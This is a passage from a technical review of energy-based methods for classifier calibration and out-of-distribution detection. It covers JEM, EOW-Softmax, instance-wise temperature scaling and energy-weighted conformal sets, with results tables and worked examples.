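Yang and Ji describe the density scores as a significant improvement on JEM, but with 10 computations the scores were worse than JEM's on all three of these datasets. Confidence was steadier than density and generally improved with more computations. With one result per setting, it is impossible to tell whether the sampler caused the jumps in the density score or whether repeated runs would also differ this much. Either way, a developer would have to test each trained model on unfamiliar images before relying on its density.

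### Corrupted images and mixed test sets

Wang and colleagues measured ECE on CIFAR-100-C, which contains CIFAR-100 test images with 19 types of corruption at five intensities. Their own method, EOW-Softmax, which adds an output for uncertainty, generally had the lowest average ECE. JEM's ECE clearly varied more across corruption types, so its average is a poor guide to its calibration on a particular corruption, such as fog or motion blur. They attribute this variation to the difficulty of training JEM, which optimizes the density separately from the classifier, but they didn't test this explanation. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling.

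Networks trained on CIFAR-100 were then tested on a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and images of house numbers. The next table shows what percentage of the predictions above each confidence threshold were correct. Every prediction on a house number counts as wrong.

| Method | No threshold | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.2 | 21.3 | 24.4 | 26.9 |
| JEM | 19.9 | 22.6 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
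| EOW-Softmax | 20.2 | 25.6 | 28.1 | 32.7 |

Both energy-based methods did better than ordinary training at every threshold above zero, but none of the three methods would be safe to use. Even with EOW-Softmax and a threshold of 0.75, two of every three accepted predictions were wrong.

When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, accuracy at a threshold of 0.75 was 58.9 percent for ordinary training, 63.2 percent for JEM and 69.0 percent for EOW-Softmax. The JEM results in this test are doubtful. One entry, 0.53, is evidently a misprint. Another puts JEM's accuracy without a threshold at 42.6 percent. If half the images came from each dataset, that figure would require JEM to classify 85 percent of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, but its accuracy in the main experiment was 70 percent.

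These results also don't include the share of familiar images that each method accepted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner and can have excellent accuracy on the cases it accepts. A fair comparison would set every method to accept the same share of familiar images, then count the unfamiliar images each one accepts.

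### A temperature for each input

Energy can also correct the confidence of a trained classifier. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) uses energy to set a separate temperature for each input.

1. Fit an ordinary temperature T₀ on held-out familiar images.
2. Compute the energy of those images and of some images that belong to none of the classes.
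3. Fit one bell curve to the energies of the correct predictions and another to those of the wrong ones. Every prediction on an unfamiliar image counts as wrong.
4. Choose θ₁ and θ₂ to minimize the squared error of the probabilities that result from the temperature below.
5. For a new input with energy E, divide all the logits by

T = T₀ − θ₁ × P_correct(E) + θ₂ × P_wrong(E)

Here P_correct and P_wrong are the heights of the two bell curves at E. Suppose T₀ is 1.5 and both θs are 5. An input with P_correct = 0.10 and P_wrong = 0.02 gets a temperature of 1.1, and one with P_correct = 0.01 and P_wrong = 0.08 gets 1.85. If a two-class network gives both inputs a margin of 3, their confidences are 0.94 and 0.84. Neither temperature changes the predicted class.

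A weakness of the formula is that both curves approach zero at extreme energies, so the temperature returns to T₀ even for inputs much stranger than any in the fitting data.

Kim and Kwon used 100 unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 3,500 for ImageNet. The table shows ECE in points, averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Energy, familiar images only | Energy, with unfamiliar images |
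|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201, CIFAR-10 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| DenseNet201, CIFAR-100 | 22.8 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 32.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| DenseNet201, ImageNet | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

On the CIFAR datasets, using energy improved calibration even without unfamiliar images. On ImageNet, the method without them had the same ECE as temperature scaling for both networks tested, so the whole gain there depended on the unfamiliar images. The method also hardly improved the separation of familiar from unfamiliar inputs. With textures as the unfamiliar images, Kim and Kwon's method had an AUROC of 0.750 on CIFAR-100 and 0.823 on ImageNet, compared with 0.748 and 0.817 for temperature scaling.

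In this comparison, ordinary temperature scaling was fitted without unfamiliar images. Roschewitz and colleagues, in a 2025 study of real dataset shifts, used the same texture photographs to fit both methods. Temperature scaling was then at least as well calibrated on shifted images as the energy-based method. They found a statistically significant difference between corrections fitted with and without the photographs, but none among those fitted with them. These results give little reason to prefer the more complicated energy-based method for real shifts.

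### Energy in conformal classification

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes, and ideally the set grows when an input is unfamiliar. Akhavan Attar and colleagues use energy to encourage this. They take an existing conformal score, which is higher for less plausible classes, and multiply it by

G(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(−β × E(x)))

where β controls the shape of the curve. This has the same effect as leaving the score alone and dividing the threshold by G(x). With β = 1, G is about 10 for an energy of −10 and 2.1 for an energy of −2. If the threshold for the multiplied scores is 9, the first input has an effective threshold of 0.9 and the second 4.2.

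The experiment calibrated a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and then tested it on photographs of places. The table shows the average number of classes per prediction set at the 90 percent confidence level for three standard conformal scores.

| Score | Familiar, without energy | Familiar, with energy | Unfamiliar, without energy | Unfamiliar, with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 86.8 |
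| RAPS | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SAPS | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

The APS sets are enormous because APS adds up the class probabilities from the most likely downwards, so its score can't exceed 1 and any effective threshold above 1 admits every class. RAPS and SAPS keep their sets small by adding a penalty for each further class. However, a user could easily mistake a set of five or six classes for an ordinary hard case, whereas a set of 87 is clearly useless.

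The coverage guarantee still holds for familiar inputs because the method treats calibration images and new images alike. It can't hold for photographs of places because no set of CIFAR-100 classes contains the right answer.

### Which signal to use for which decision

When an image belongs to a known class, whether the classifier should act alone depends on how likely its prediction is to be right, so the threshold should apply to calibrated confidence. Energy can't replace calibrated confidence, because the scale of energy differs between networks and an energy of −7 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate.

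Energy from an ordinary classifier is a good first choice for rejecting images that belong to no known class. It takes almost no extra computation, but it should be compared with confidence on several kinds of unfamiliar image, including some that resemble the known classes. There is little reason to train a JEM for this purpose, because its density score did worse than the ordinary network's confidence on four of the six sets in the original tests.

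Developers usually tune the energy threshold on validation data, and *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) points out that such thresholds have no formal guarantee on new kinds of input. The paper also describes how to treat detection as a conformal test. For example, one can combine the energies of 999 held-out familiar images with that of a new image, and reject the new image if its energy is among the 50 highest of the 1,000. This rejects 5 percent of familiar images on average, but it doesn't guarantee catching any given share of unfamiliar ones.

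A system that acts alone should require an image to pass both the energy check and the confidence threshold. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the energy check passes 95 percent of the familiar images and 33 percent of the unfamiliar ones, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The check then sends 495 familiar and 67 unfamiliar images to a person. The other 33 unfamiliar images go on to the confidence check, so the sample used to measure the final error rate has to include such images.

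Images from a new scanner usually still show known classes, so it makes more sense to correct the classifier's confidence than to reject them all and leave the work to people. For a single network, the simplest option is temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on data that includes some unfamiliar images. A separate temperature for each input is worth using only if it does better on labelled images from that scanner. Where a person makes the final choice from a shortlist, energy-weighted conformal sets are useful, provided the person knows that a very long list may mean none of the classes is right.
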